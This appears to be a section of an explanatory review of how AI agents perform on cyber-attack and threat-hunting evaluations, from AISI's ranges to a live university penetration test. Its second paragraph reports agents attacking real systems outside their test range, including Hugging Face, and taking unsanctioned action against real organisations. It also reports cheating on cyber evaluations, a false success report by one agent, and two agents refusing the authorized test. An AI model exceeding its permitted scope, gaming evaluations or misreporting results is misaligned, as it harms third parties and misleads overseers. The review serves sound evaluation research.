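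Trial and error is also dangerous on a live network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of language model agents on a university's network and lists the risks. Scanning can slow down services that people need, and a successful attack can change or expose their data. An RL agent in training would run those risks over thousands of episodes, starting with more or less random moves.

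Language model agents in emulated ranges can attack targets outside the range, because their commands work on real software. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents working on a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An agent in CAGE 4 can't do this, because it can only choose actions from the simulator's list.

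### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 hosts in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

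AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the same model. The latest scores come from a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) published the results in July and updated them on 12 August.

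| Model | Attempts finished | Mean steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models by August | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that finish at similar rates. If two models were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The mean number of steps uses more information from each run, and it rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 28.5 for the strongest models of August, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the same May tests, the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.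 That range centres on industrial control systems, and the April version had got stuck in the range's office network.

Neither range has an active defender or penalises a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The Last Ones was also deliberately built with a route to the goal. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The lack of a defender probably matters, since even the rule-based defender in NetSecGame halved GPT-4's win rate in the full network. Mythos Preview is a far stronger model, but AISI's ranges do not test whether it can avoid detection.

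AISI has announced ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. No post title on its blog up to late October 2026 mentions results from these ranges.

The score also depends on how many tokens a model may use. On the range, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that size cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI adds that a model's progress along the steps doesn't show why it stalls. It may lack the skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan, as Mamun and colleagues' attackers did. Cheating, which AISI reported in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, further complicates the results.

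### Newer models and harder targets

Booz Allen, a US consultancy, ranks models on a corporate test network of its own. Each model controls an attacking machine and issues commands without any supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that in the first edition, from September 2026, only Claude Mythos among 18 models completed the attack when starting without credentials. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 to Mythos's 80. Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Mythos when Booz Allen gave it a harness, a program that connects the model to tools and keeps it on task. The status summary that Bogdanov and colleagues gave their defenders had a similar but smaller effect.

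The 28 October update of Booz Allen (2026) lists 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranks first and took full control of the test network in every attempt, both with and without a stolen credential. Booz Allen's account mentions sensors and logs that record the attack and verify the result, but nobody who acts on them, although The Next Web describes the network as defended. The firm sells a product that defends against autonomous attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the threat.

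Some tests use targets that are hard to break into, but nobody responds to the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the testing firm Irregular's work with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts on ten multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, reports that Astra broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests, and partly for this reason rated it "Critical" on its cyber risk scale. The two organisations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". Neither organisation's results cover a defender who isolates or restores machines during the attack, which KEEP and H-MARL Expert both do.

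### Security puzzles, a year apart

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, gave novices and more technical users eight hours to solve security puzzles with help from chatbots built on the strongest models of August 2025. The help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same puzzles to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself. The agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained almost no security knowledge, and a human stepped in only when a process hung.

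The improvement between the studies doesn't measure progress in models alone, because the later study used newer models and also let them act directly, whereas the chatbots could only advise a person. Sperisen and colleagues appear to have run the agents themselves, so their claim about novices is an inference from how simple the prompts were.

In tests on real machines, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Some of the reported times may therefore be too short. Simulators avoid this problem because every episode starts from a clean state.

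The puzzles are also passive targets. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such tests are close to saturation and that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Ten security professionals each received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The agents used the same type of machine as the professionals and had the same boundaries. In ARTEMIS, the agent the researchers designed themselves, a supervising model gives tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks each finding before submission. The system also takes notes, clears its memory and resumes, so that it can work for many hours.

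Nobody knew in advance how many weaknesses the network had, so a success rate was impossible. Judges instead scored each valid finding. The score adds the difficulty of detecting the weakness, the difficulty of exploiting it and a weight for its severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Suppose a finding has a detection difficulty of 3, an exploitation difficulty of 4 and a severity weight of 5. A participant who exploited it would get 12 points. One who only confirmed that it existed would get

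3 − 0.2 × 4 + 5 = 7.2.

The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57 | 23.6 |
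| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80 | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration outscored nine of the ten professionals, and the one who beat it had studied the network from outside before the timed test began. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so its score depended heavily on the program it ran in. Three other agents found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled in the opening stage.

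The ARTEMIS variant that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. They emphasise cost and cite $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but that figure is for the variant with GPT-5, which came seventh. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the models' usage fees, not the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

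The agents' errors resemble those in simulator traces. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login after the server had sent it back to the login page. It also tended to submit a minor finding and move on, and so missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found on the same machine. When the researchers gave it hints about four weaknesses it had missed, ARTEMIS found each at least once, so it seems to have more trouble noticing what is worth pursuing than carrying out the attack.

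Even in this study, nobody defended the network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The study is also small, with ten people and one run of each ARTEMIS variant, and its models all date from 2025.

### Finding an attack in raw logs

On defence, the evidence from real data is much less favourable to language models. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests threat hunting, the search for signs of an intruder whom no alarm has reported. It mixes recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times shifted and the names disguised, into databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent gets no hints, queries the database repeatedly and must flag the exact time of each malicious event.

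Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 simulated attack campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to flag at least half the events in every category of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 reached that mark in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models, including GPT-5, reached it in none.

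A model can find at least half the events in five categories and under 4% overall only if the events are very unevenly spread across categories or the pass mark counts something coarser than single events. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* lists a separate coverage score, 0.46 for Opus 4.6, which points to the second explanation. It also reports that the same model found 4.49% of flags at $17.98 per run, perhaps from another version of the leaderboard, and that GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07. With either set of figures, the models missed more than 95% of the events. Simbian, a company in the AI security operations market, produced the benchmark, so an independent replication would be valuable.

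This result affects how to interpret the simulator scores, because the alerts in CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel, like the status summary in CAGE 2, give the defender most of the evidence it would otherwise have to find. A model that defends well in these simulators has shown that it can choose a response, but not that it can find the evidence itself.

Chona and colleagues packaged the benchmark in Gymnasium, the standard interface for RL environments, but report scores only for language models. A conventional PPO policy would be hard to apply because the possible queries don't form a fixed list. The benchmark also has no live opponent, since the attack is a recording that the agent's flags don't change.

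Language models do better at looking for weaknesses before an attack. Over two weeks in 2026, engineers at AISI used several frontier models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real ones, including a previously unnoticed mistake that let a malicious user impersonate others. Experts directed the work, and the case study doesn't measure how often the models were wrong.

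### Attack and defence scored side by side

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, scored attack and defence in the same matches. In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team defends its own and attacks the other's, and loses points when its own services go down. The researchers ran 23 matches of 15 minutes. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all using Claude Sonnet 4. With two teams per match, this gives 46 results for each role.

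| Role and criterion | Successes out of 46 | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3 |
| Attack: captured an ordinary user's flag | 7 | 15.2 |
| Attack: captured the administrator's flag | 1 | 2.2 |
| Defence: detected a weakness | 28 | 60.9 |
| Defence: patched a weakness | 25 | 54.3 |
| Defence: patched, with services fully available | 11 | 23.9 |
| Defence: the same, and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2 |

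Defenders patched a weakness significantly more often than attackers got in (p = 0.019). When a successful defence also required full availability, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.81). Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost some availability, often because the agent had also changed settings that weren't vulnerable. CAGE 4 similarly penalises defenders for stopping users from working.

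This result doesn't refute the claim that AI favours attackers, although Balassone and colleagues present it as a refutation. The lack of a significant difference in 46 results doesn't establish equality, since the true rate of patching that keeps the service available could be anywhere from about 14% to 38%. The criteria also aren't equivalent, because getting in is the start of an attack, and only one attacker went on to capture the administrator's flag.

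The strictest defence figure, 15.2%, understates how well the defenders did. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, but the figure also excludes teams that kept intruders out without a patch or with some downtime. Many of those teams probably survived because their opponents were weak. The contests are better evidence about how to score defence than about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because matches lasted 15 minutes, humans sometimes redirected the agents, and the researchers worked for the company behind the agent software. The platform closed in June 2025, so nobody can rerun the contests on it with a newer model.

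### How far these models are from those tested against RL

Most language models that researchers have compared with trained policies are small or mid-tier, from GPT-4o-mini on CAGE 4 to gpt-oss-120b in NetSecGame. The Decoder describes the line for GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, as flattening out early on AISI's chart of The Last Ones, though AISI gave GPT-4o only 10 million tokens.

AISI's trend on shorter tasks gives a rough size for the gap. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. From January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, to April 2026 is 15 months, which makes

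2^(15 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 9.

A model on the trend in April 2026 would therefore handle tasks about nine times as long as one on the trend when o3-mini appeared. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. But the tasks involve attacking real software, so this factor can't be converted into points on CAGE 4.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a 2026 frontier model with a trained RL agent in the same environment. Two studies come closest. *Ask the Expert* used a small 2026 Google model, but only to adjust an RL agent's reward. Bogdanov and colleagues ran recent mid-tier models on CAGE 2 but took the RL scores from elsewhere.

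For an attacker, cost doesn't explain the absence. The language model attacker that used the most tokens in *No One Architecture Fits All* used about 217,000 per CAGE 4 episode. Two hundred such episodes would use about 43 million tokens, less than half the allowance for one attempt at The Last Ones, and would cost about $37 at the price AISI paid for Opus 4.6. A frontier model might write much longer replies, but even ten times that cost would be modest for a research group.

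A frontier model would be harder to test as a defender, because a team of five needs up to 2,500 replies per CAGE 4 episode, and getting an official score would take days even with GPT-4o-mini. Calling the model only every 20 steps, as in the hybrid attacker of Shaikh and colleagues, would cut this to 125 replies per episode, but a trained policy or a script would have to act on the steps in between.
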